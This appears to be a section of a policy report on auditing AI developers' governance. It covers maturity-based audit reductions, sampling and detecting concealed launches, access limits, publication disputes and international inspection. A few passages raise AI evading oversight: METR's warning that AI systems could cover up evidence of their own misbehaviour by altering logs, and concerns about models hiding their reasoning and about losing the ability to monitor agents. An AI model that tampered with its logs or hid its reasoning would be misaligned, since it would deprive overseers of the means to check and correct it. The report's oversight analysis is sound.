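Certifiers already shorten audits for companies with mature management systems, within limits. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, sets the rules for audits of quality, environmental and workplace safety systems. Under its *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), known as MD 5, a certifier first looks up a number of days based mainly on how many people the system covers and how risky or complex their work is. It then adds time for complications, such as heavy regulation, and subtracts time for advantages, including "maturity of management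 system".

The deductions cannot total more than 30%. If the table gives ten days, even the most mature company gets an audit of at least seven days. Auditors should normally spend at least 80% of that time on the audit itself, rather than on planning and writing. High-risk work, such as nuclear or medical activities, normally needs more time, which can cancel out a deduction for maturity. The deductions can be larger for companies with many sites. European Accreditation's *Question 37.5 Calculation of audit time* explains that the total reduction for a single sampled site can reach 50%.

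MD 5 sets stricter rules for workplace safety, where a failure can injure someone. During the first three-year certification cycle, auditors must observe at least one shift during office hours and one outside them. They may drop the second shift from their yearly visits only in later cycles, and only if they judge the company's system to be mature. Certifiers can design individual audit programmes for established clients, but not for workplace safety.

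ISO/IEC 42006 takes a similar approach to AI. According to the clauses that NABCB reproduces, certifiers must adjust their audit programme to the client's size, complexity, "demonstrated level of management system effectiveness" and earlier audit results. The final draft from ISO/IEC includes an annex on audit time that covers adjustments and departures from the baseline. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by a firm that sells such services, gives a baseline of 17.5 auditor days for a company with several AI roles and between 126 and 175 people working on AI. If MD 5's 30% limit on reductions applied, maturity could shorten that company's audit by up to about five days.

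Under the standard, a client's record also affects whether it can be audited remotely. Before a remote audit, the certifier must analyse the risks, including how well earlier remote audits of that client went, and it may not proceed remotely if the risk to the audit's effectiveness is unacceptable. However good the client's record is, the certifier must carry out an on-site surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in years when the client renews its certificate. A client that refuses this audit loses its certification, at least temporarily. Certifiers can also audit at short notice or unannounced after a complaint or a major change.

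These rules record what certifiers have agreed to do, so they are good evidence that shortening audits for mature companies is workable, but only weak evidence that this is safe. Testing whether shorter audits miss more failures would require giving similar companies audits of different lengths and comparing the results.

### How the aviation agency chooses between documents and visits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well states oversee the safety of their airlines, airports and air traffic control. It monitors states continuously, using their self-assessments and other information. It chooses between activities including full on-site audits, shorter visits to confirm that a state has corrected earlier problems, and off-site validation, in which ICAO's experts check the corrections from documents.

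ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight elements. The first five concern what the state has set up: laws, regulations, an aviation authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three concern how the state uses them to license and certify, carry out surveillance and resolve safety problems. ICAO can generally validate only the first five off-site, and only once the state reports that it has completed its corrective actions and submits the evidence. It normally has to visit to check the other three, for example to confirm that inspectors are inspecting airlines.

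For AI developers too, the choice between a documentation review and an on-site audit should depend partly on what the auditor needs to confirm. She could confirm from documents that a developer has added a missing rule to its safety framework, even if its governance is immature. But she would need direct evidence that staff follow the rule, however good the developer's governance is. Maturity also plays a part at ICAO, which considers a state's record and the progress it reports.

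### Boeing

The best-known example of the risk in relying on a mature company is the US Federal Aviation Administration's delegation of work to Boeing. The agency has long let employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work, because it has too few engineers to do it all and the companies know their aircraft best. In 2009 it gave Boeing broad authority to manage these employees. Boeing had decades of experience, extensive procedures and a strong safety record, so by most outward signs it was the kind of company that would earn a lighter audit.

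Boeing then developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus. Its flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful, and important officials at the agency did not know the full extent of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

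During an investigation it reported on in 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. A maturity grade based on procedures would not capture this sort of information, and a regulator doing less of the work itself also had fewer chances to notice it.

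The case is a limited counterexample. Delegation goes further than a lighter audit because the company's employees do part of the regulator's job, whereas an auditor who examines four launches instead of eight does not hand the other four to the developer to approve. The committee also found that the agency's managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging, so closer involvement would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. And the United States delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, and one disaster cannot show that delegation does more harm than good overall.

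But the Boeing case does show that maturity can decline without an outsider noticing, and that commercial pressure can cause the decline just when the stakes are rising. AI developers are under very similar pressure. In 2019 the agency took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency's inspectors taking alternate weeks. If the inspectors find more faults in their weeks than Boeing finds in its own, the agency has reason to withdraw that permission.

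### The circularity objection

If it takes an audit to find out whether a developer is mature, maturity can't determine how intensive the first audit should be. Every developer of similar models should therefore begin with an equally intensive audit, regardless of how mature it says it is. The results can then determine how intensive the next audit is, and that audit can revise the maturity grade. This isn't circular, because each audit is planned using evidence from the previous one. Financial auditors and certifiers work in roughly this way.

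A subtler version of the objection, and one that is harder to answer, is that once a developer has earned lighter audits, those audits may not reveal that it no longer deserves them. An AAL-1 audit cannot catch staff who ignore the documents, so a developer audited yearly at AAL-1 could keep a good grade long after its staff had stopped following the rules.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's release gate has stopped working, and that each audit is an independent attempt to detect this and never raises a false alarm. If a light audit has a 10% chance of detecting a broken gate, three clean audits in a row reduce the chance that the gate is broken only to about 24%. If a deep audit has a 50% chance, three clean ones reduce it to about 5%. A series of clean light audits is therefore very weak evidence that the gate works.

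An auditor should therefore renew a developer's maturity grade only on evidence that could have shown the grade to be wrong. If lighter audits cannot supply such evidence, the developer needs an occasional deep audit, and its lighter audits should still include a few deep checks that the developer cannot predict.

### Rules based on maturity, risk or both

The table uses the audit risk model to compare three of the rules for four imaginary developers, with the same illustrative control risks as before and an inherent risk of 0.9. It assumes that the right target is 1% for developers of dangerous models and 5% for the others. Each figure is the highest detection risk that the rule allows, so a lower figure means a more intensive audit.

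| Developer | Maturity only | Risk only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature, dangerous models | 19% | 1% | 4% |
| Immature, dangerous models | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Mature, less dangerous models | 19% | 6% | 19% |
| Immature, less dangerous models | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The maturity-only rule applies the 5% target to every developer. Its worst error is with the mature developer of dangerous models, whose audit may miss almost one failure in five when it should miss no more than one in 27. Under this rule, scarce auditors are also poorly used, because they go to the immature developer of less dangerous models instead.

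The risk-only rule ignores controls and treats every developer as immature. In this example it never results in too light an audit, but it wastes effort on the two mature developers. It is also much easier to apply, since a regulator can measure capability or computing power more reliably than it can judge whether a committee is willing to say no. While maturity grades remain unreliable, it is reasonable to accept some wasted effort to avoid the first rule's mistake. Capability is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a less capable model can still do serious harm if it has access to a power grid or a hospital.

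A rule based on both risk and maturity is the best of the three if the grades are accurate. Risk should set the target, and maturity can then reduce the work within a fixed limit, as in MD 5, so that an error in the grade does limited damage. The reduction should apply to the number of repeated checks, never to the auditor's right to see evidence. An auditor who has confirmed that the approval system works might examine fewer ordinary launches in detail, but she should still have access to the log for any of them.

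Promising lighter audits once governance matures might encourage developers to improve it. The saving in fees is probably too small to matter to a large company, but less disruption to its staff and fewer launch delays could matter a lot. The same incentive could lead a company to make its governance look better on paper, and it adds to the pressure on auditors to please a client they want to keep.

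Every developer, however mature, should undergo a minimum audit. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the minimum, but this is too low for governance because it leaves the auditor dependent on the company's documents. A better minimum would require the auditor to extract the year's deployment log herself, match every launch to an approval and examine at least one launch in depth. This might take a couple of weeks at a developer with good records.

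Random audits would deal with the developers that this minimum misses. Choosing launches and controls at random would work better than choosing companies, because there are so few large developers that a regulator auditing one in five might examine only one or two a year. If a developer has 12 launches in a year and the auditor picks three at random for deep examination, a single bad launch has a 25% chance of being picked. That chance alone would not deter much, but the company would have to prepare every launch as if it might be chosen.

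If auditors used the same lottery at every developer, they could also compare how often they found failures at those with high and low grades. After several years, the comparison would begin to show whether mature governance makes failures less likely.

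## Limits on access and tests for concealment

An auditor who picks launches at random can learn little if the developer withholds their records or the list of launches is incomplete. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence, but the auditor can often address those concerns by examining it in a different way. Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with because she has to look for events that nobody disclosed to her.

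### Reasons to withhold evidence

Trade secrets have caused the most open argument over auditors' access. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. An auditor who cannot see how the developer built a model cannot rule out that training taught it to hide its reasoning. She also cannot confirm that engineers described a late change accurately to the committee that approved the launch.

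Where access is limited, an auditor can recover much of it by reading the material on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for this, including document review rooms, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that expire automatically. These take staff time, which a company may be short of. If only part of the audit team may see the most sensitive items, as Brundage and colleagues expect, the rest can check their colleagues' reasoning but not whether they read the material correctly. At least two people should therefore read these items, preferably from different organisations.

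Auditors who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. A ban on individuals would do little harm, since METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the ban covered whole organisations, the few qualified ones would soon be unavailable to other developers. A company observer is reasonable in a reading room, but would ruin an interview about whether a manager pressured the committee.

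Developers guard model weights because anyone who copies them has the model. Charnock and colleagues note that even testers with limited technical access may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design if they can see the probabilities behind its answers. Without deep access, outsiders cannot draw conclusions about what the model could do if someone altered it. But a governance auditor seldom needs the weights. She needs only a cryptographic fingerprint of each version to confirm that the committee approved the model that customers later used.

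Three techniques allow deeper analysis without handing over the weights:

- With structured access, the auditor sends her analysis through an interface, the developer's machines run it, and she receives the result.
- A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which an agreed program can work on confidential data and release only its output.
- A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result, which reveals nothing else about the data.

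Structured access is practical now, but Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. For example, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

A developer may also doubt that the auditor can keep its secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes login methods that work only on approved devices, a list of approved programs that blocks all others from running on staff computers, and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to access. This is METR's account of its own security, but a developer could have that security tested, as it would for any supplier that holds its data.

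Customer privacy mostly affects conclusions about live use, such as whether staff responded to alerts about misuse. To check a release gate, the auditor needs to know when a customer first used the model and which version it was, so the developer can remove names and conversations from the log before she sees it. For the alerts, she could write a query, watch an engineer run it on the full data and take away only the counts. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. If the developer's model writes the summary, the auditor should first test the model on records whose contents she knows.

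Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In the United States, a company that shows these communications to an outside auditor generally gives up the attorney-client privilege in them, and people suing it could then demand to see them. A company therefore has a good reason to withhold them even from an auditor it trusts, and the audit loses some of the best evidence of what managers knew after an incident and how they decided what to disclose. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the auditor can still ask for system logs, a factual timeline and interviews with the engineers. She should also ask for a privilege log, which lists every withheld document with its date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it. She can then see whether the safety committee copies a lawyer into all its messages.

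Export law restricts who can see the evidence. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even in an office in California. The scope of these rules can change quickly. In January 2025 the US government issued a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. An audit could be unable to reach conclusions about security or computing hardware if the only qualified specialist is barred from the evidence because of their nationality. The developer can apply for a licence, or the auditor can assign that part of the work to colleagues who are legally allowed to see the evidence. State secrets are harder to work around, because the company has no authority to release them.

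### When a summary is enough

If none of these arrangements works, a third party that both sides trust could read the material and tell the auditor what it found. This works well for narrow factual questions. For example, a retired judge could read privileged emails and confirm that the chief executive learned of an incident on 6 May, without revealing any legal advice.

Relying on a trusted reader works less well when the answer is a matter of judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for people to rely on opaque judgement. She says that companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider can verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A trusted reader who reported only that "the model is safe" would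 therefore be asking others to accept the reader's method as well as the finding. Cotra's objection applies much less to a report that a committee met at 16:00 on a certain day, since everyone agrees on how to establish that.

More documents do not always help either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He exaggerates, since an auditor can search a million documents to check whether an approval is missing. But a developer can make that check much harder by supplying everything without an index, and an employee who knows the system can show the auditor where to look in a few minutes.

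### The dispute over publication

The public learns only what auditors can publish, however much they see. In September 2026 the two leading companies seemed to agree that evaluators should control what they publish. Amodei said that outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 18 September evaluators published their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that also opposes commercial ties with developers. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

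Reuters reported on 13 October that the companies were taking a harder line in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind already in use that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

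Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

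These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers. OpenAI's right to redact could also give the company considerable editorial control, depending on how much it treats as confidential.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings and could make only narrow redactions. The proposal probably did not cause this decision, since the talks had already shifted the week before. The proposal is fairly modest, because METR accepts that developers will redact some material and asks that readers be able to find out about the redactions.

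A report that printed customers' names or a way round the safeguards would do harm, so Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made the better objection that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The people who decide whether a detail is commercially sensitive work for the company that the detail might embarrass. An arbiter who could read the redacted and unredacted versions and rule on disputes would deal with her objection better than a promise of restraint.

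For now, readers have to rely on evaluators' own statements about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assures them that, except where the text notes it, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their October review, that it made no redactions, and that its comments led to minor changes which left every conclusion as it was. (The review came out five days after Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, but Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before then, on the old terms.)

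Such statements cover what the company removed, but the evaluator may also have left things out. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. They planned a single two-day visit but ended up spending six days there over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that their drafting, editing and redacting had been influenced by the concern that a developer might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident.

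They deserve credit for saying so, but the admission shows that a developer can influence a report without demanding any changes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right of access would help more than better publication terms, because an auditor who can return without an invitation has less reason to soften her report.

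### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Wall Street Journal's first report, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation. The report did not name the organisation or connect the dismissals with the investigation.

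Korbak named METR in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the company actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

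OpenAI said its investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something the rules forbid. OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot judge. The most important question for future audits is whether employees can know in advance what they may say. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in a staff memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.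 Mowshowitz objects that the company would say this whether or not it meant it.

A written term in the audit contract would be more convincing. It could let employees answer any question within the audit's scope and require the company to take any complaint about an answer to the auditor, who is already bound by confidentiality. The company could still discipline someone who sold secrets to a rival. The auditor could also record how many employees decline interviews each year, because a sharp rise after a dismissal would itself be a finding.

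### When the developer still refuses

Suppose the auditor asks for a year's deployment log and receives ten months of it. The developer withholds May and June because of customer confidentiality, and turns down her offer to read those months on its premises with the names removed.

The auditor should at least state the limit on her scope: "We did not examine launches in May and June, because the developer did not give us the log." This statement belongs beside the conclusion, since few readers will look for it in an appendix.

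The auditor may also have to change her conclusion. ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, was written for financial statements, but its distinctions also suit governance audits. If the missing evidence could matter but affects only a limited part of the subject, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, roughly "except for May and June, the developer applied its release gate to every launch". If the gap could undermine the whole conclusion, she disclaims, meaning she gives no opinion. Missing evidence for May and June would justify a qualified opinion if those months were quiet, but she should probably disclaim if the developer launched its most powerful model in June.

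When the client imposes the limit, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask the client to remove it, inform the board and look for other evidence. If the gap in evidence is serious enough for a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and legal. Under the standard, missing evidence does not justify an adverse opinion, because an adverse opinion states that the accounts are wrong and the auditor needs evidence that they are.

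Courts sometimes go further and draw an adverse inference, which means that when a party fails to produce evidence it controls, the court infers that the evidence would have hurt its case. An auditor can use the same reasoning to judge how likely a violation is, but she should not report the inference as proven. How much a refusal should worry her depends on how often an honest developer would refuse.

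Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer bypassed its gate in May or June. Suppose also that 80% of developers that had done so would refuse to share the log, and that 20% of honest developers would also refuse, to protect their customers. A refusal then raises the chance of a bypass to about 31%. The auditor could next offer to read the log on the developer's premises with the names removed. If only 2% of honest developers would refuse both requests, while every developer that refused the first to hide a bypass would refuse again, a second refusal raises the chance to about 82%. Secure access methods are therefore useful even when a developer rejects them, because each offer leaves fewer innocent reasons to refuse. The auditor should still check that the developer understood the offer, since a cautious lawyer may refuse everything out of habit.

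### What a random sample can find

Even with full access, an auditor may have too many records to read. A developer has few major launches in a year, but it may make hundreds of smaller release decisions, such as giving employees a new internal model or changing a safeguard. Suppose that 1% of these decisions bypassed the procedure. If the auditor draws n records at random from a very large set, her chance of finding at least one bypass is:

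chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of records involve a bypass, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 45% chance of finding at least one. She would need to check 299 to raise that chance to 95%. If she finds none in 60, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a bypass rate above about 5%.

The auditor's chance of finding a bypass improves a little when there are fewer decisions to sample. If five of the year's 500 decisions bypassed the procedure, a sample of 60 records would give her a 47% chance of finding at least one. She would need 225 records for a 95% chance, and at that point she might as well read all 500.

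The formula holds only if every decision has the same chance of selection. If the developer picks the records and knows which decisions were improper, it can leave those out, and the auditor could read 300 clean files without learning anything about the rest. If the developer picks 40 records and the auditor picks 20, her 20 give her an 18% chance of finding a bypass, and the other 40 may add nothing. She should therefore choose all the record numbers herself, at random, from a list the developer can no longer change, and collect the records before anyone has time to edit them.

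Missing records are a worse problem, because people who skip a procedure often skip its paperwork too. Suppose there were 1,000 decisions, ten of them bypassed the gate, and eight of those ten left no record. The register then holds 992 decisions, only two of them improper, and a random sample of 60 has about a 12% chance of including at least one of the two. An auditor who read the entire register would still find only two of the ten bypasses, and would find none if all ten had gone unrecorded. The auditor therefore has to start from evidence that a launch creates whether or not anyone approves it.

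### Looking for what nobody recorded

Four tests can help with this, and each is suited to a different kind of concealment.

| Test | What it can reveal | Whether it works today | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-use accounts | Large undisclosed training runs | Roughly | The auditor knows about all the chips |
| Tamper-evident logs | Records that someone changed or deleted | Yes, once the developer installs them | The original entries were true and complete |
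| Unannounced visits | Practice that differs from what the company prepares for auditors | Yes, where a contract or law allows them | Nobody can hide the evidence before the auditor sees it |
| Protected staff reports | Pressure, private decisions and unrecorded launches | In part | Somebody knows, and trusts the protection |

A computing-use account compares the chip-hours a developer had available with the uses it declares. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its declared training, customer service and idle time add up to 69 million, the auditor can ask about the remaining 3 million, which would be enough to run about 4,000 chips all month. She should also check the developer's figures against electricity bills, cloud invoices and suppliers' delivery records, because a developer that wanted to hide a training run could rent chips elsewhere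 or label the run as customer service. Accounts this precise belong to AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible in January 2026.

This test is nearly useless for finding a bypassed release gate. A preview for fifty employees might need eight chips, which is less than 0.01% of that month's capacity and far too little to stand out.

Tamper-evident logs are better suited to releases. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters or deletes an old entry breaks every later link. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. The technique is decades old and cheap. It doesn't protect against someone failing to log a release, but engineers can reduce that risk by designing the release system so that no model can run until the log contains an approval. The auditor then has to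 check whether a model can reach users without going through that system.

AI systems, as well as people at the company, might alter a log. In a 6 October post listed in its *Updates*, METR warns that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour and recommends treating the tools staff use to monitor them as critical to security. At a minimum, an AI agent should not have permission to edit the log of its own actions.

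An unannounced visit prevents the company from preparing. Since most of the evidence about a release is digital, an unannounced request can often achieve the same thing. For example, the auditor can ask to see every model running at that moment, watch an engineer produce the list, and compare it with the approvals. Auditors can do this now wherever the contract obliges the developer to respond within the hour. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, the fuller transcripts came only on the third visit. The test assumes that the engineer can see all the company's systems, including any that it rents.

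Employees can tell auditors about things that leave no technical trace, such as a manager's threat or an agreement to call a launch an experiment. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list private auditors. Until it does, the audit contract has to protect employees who report to auditors, and the dismissals at OpenAI will make some employees doubt that a contract is enough.

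An anonymous tip can still reveal its source if only five people were in the room. An auditor should therefore use a tip to decide where to look, and then prove the point from other evidence so that her report does not expose the source. This would also let Apollo's assessors at OpenAI publish a finding that began with a conversation, since their terms allow them to report what they can establish independently. A lack of tips is somewhat reassuring, but only if the auditor has reason to think that employees know about the channel and are not afraid to use it.

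All four tests could still miss a small launch that stayed out of the log, used few chips and involved three loyal managers. An auditor who has run them can reasonably conclude that no large undisclosed training run took place and that nobody altered the approvals after the event, but she should not certify that every launch went through the gate.

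## Audits across national borders

The tests for concealment work only if someone can reach the evidence. An inspector from a foreign state or an international body generally cannot enter a developer's premises without the consent of the host country's government.

### The host state's consent

A state can regulate some conduct abroad, but it cannot send officials there to enforce its rules. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The European Commission can therefore require a Californian developer that sells in Europe to comply with the AI Act, but its officials cannot search the developer's office in San Francisco. International bodies cannot do so either unless states have given them that power.

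Private auditors don't exercise state power, so METR did not need a treaty to send six people to Anthropic. But the host state can limit what auditors see, as US export rules do for foreign nationals. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If a foreign regulator demanded a deployment log from a developer in Hangzhou, the developer might break Chinese law by providing it and foreign law by refusing.

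A foreign authority that cannot visit usually relies on a documentation review, with all its weaknesses and little prospect of following it up on site. Remote access is somewhat better, because an official could choose what to search for in the deployment log and watch over a video link while an engineer runs the searches. She would still be unable to confirm that the engineer was searching the real system, and the host state might object that this amounted to an inspection.

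The other substitute is for the host country's own authorities to inspect the developer and share what they find. They can enter legally and without notice, and they may already hold the necessary clearances. But foreigners have to trust them, and a government that wants its developers to win may not inspect them thoroughly. The FDA accepts drug inspections by certain European regulators, but only after assessing how well each regulator works.

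A state can also give another state a reason to consent to inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, spent more than a decade trying to inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese authorities objected, citing sovereignty and state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges after three years without inspections, and in August 2022 China signed an agreement to allow them. PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two firms. They chose which files to review, saw them in full, and found significant deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed.

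China let American inspectors examine sensitive records when about 200 companies would otherwise have lost their US listings. However, the inspectors worked in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland, and accounting files are less sensitive than an AI developer's training data. The United States also has less leverage over Chinese AI developers, because several of them publish their model weights for anyone to download and can therefore reach American users without a listing or a sale.

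### Inspecting developers or certifying their regulators

An international body could inspect AI developers directly, or it could audit each state's system for overseeing them, as the UN's aviation agency does with states and their airlines. For example, it could check for itself whether a developer applied its release gate to every model it launched last year, or it could assess how the state's regulator checks this.

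| | International inspectors audit the developer | International body audits the state's oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a launch | The deployment log, the approval and interviews | The national regulator's file on the launch |
| Who sees the developer's secrets | Foreign nationals | Mostly the host state's officials |
| How a bad launch could escape notice | The developer hides it | The developer hides it, or the regulator ignores it |
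| Whom an adverse finding affects | One company | The state, and potentially all its companies |

An audit of a state's oversight can go beyond reading its laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rates each country separately on whether it has the required rules and whether it gets results. Its assessors visit the country and interview banks as well as officials. Assessors in an AI equivalent could ask a regulator how many release gates it had examined, select a few of its files to review and talk to the developers concerned. They would learn a good deal about the regulator but much less about any particular launch.

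*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for auditing states. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, explicitly not firms or AI projects, for compliance with minimum standards. National regulators would apply the standards to developers, for example through licences and outside audits.

Trager and colleagues argue that because AI can do harm far from where it was built, one state's lax rules endanger others. States may also loosen their rules to help their own companies, which pushes others to do the same. But states with leading developers will not want foreign inspectors near valuable technology. If domestic regulators inspect developers instead, those states can design the agencies to protect secrets, and the regulators can respond quickly when a developer breaks a rule. Trager and colleagues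 leave out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect arms control to be slow and because private companies were producing most of the leading models in 2023.

Member states would enforce certification through trade by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. In a stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Sanctions usually fail because each state hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Here the restrictions would apply automatically, and states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

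In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and that their trade policies would draw in the rest. The international body could also monitor firms directly for states that lack a regulator and ask for help, so the two designs can be combined.

The import ban looks very hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to write the software in a washing machine, and so many companies now use AI that the ban could cover almost anything. Decertifying a state because its regulator overlooked one developer's launches would also punish exporters who had nothing to do with AI, and certifiers would be very reluctant to decertify the United States or China. Because the ban would depend on where the AI came from rather than on any fault in the product, it would also invite a challenge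 under trade law. Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to this problem.

A more serious weakness is that the proposal protects secrets by putting the host country's officials between the developer and the outside world, and those are the people a rival state trusts least. The arrangement could work well between allies.

The military exclusion leaves another gap, since a developer might move its riskiest work into a defence contract. National rules have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that governments often do not publish their rules for those fields.

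### Governance audits in treaty proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaties and other agreements that researchers have proposed since 2023. Most of these proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so the proposals differ much more in which models they would cover than in the type of rule.

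Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that, above the threshold, requires audits of models, information security and governance. The governance audit would assess whether a developer has sufficient risk management procedures and a safety culture, in which its people give safety the attention it deserves. Accredited private firms could carry it out under public oversight. Government institutes or other public bodies would evaluate the models, and states would have to pause development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

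This division of labour relies on other researchers' claim that governance audits are less likely than deep model tests to require sensitive information. That is true of an organisation chart, but the documents behind a release decision can show what a model can do, where its safeguards are weak and when a competitor plans to launch, all of which would interest a foreign intelligence service. A private auditor from a rival state would probably not be allowed to read them, while one from the developer's own country could read them but might not convince the rival state.

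Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models built in their own jurisdictions, so the parties would have to accept one another's results. Governance audits would need the same kind of mutual recognition, with agreed criteria and some way to check the other side's auditors.

The treaty would also provide for routine inspections and for challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another of breaking the rules. An international institution might carry them out to reduce suspicion between states. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows challenge inspections, but no state requested one in its first 25 years. Accusing another state of cheating harms diplomatic relations, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

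Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence more feasible than satellite and other remote sensing, and inspections less feasible than either. The two more feasible methods can help find chips and data centres but cannot show whether a committee approved a model before its launch, so governance is among the hardest subjects to verify from outside a country.

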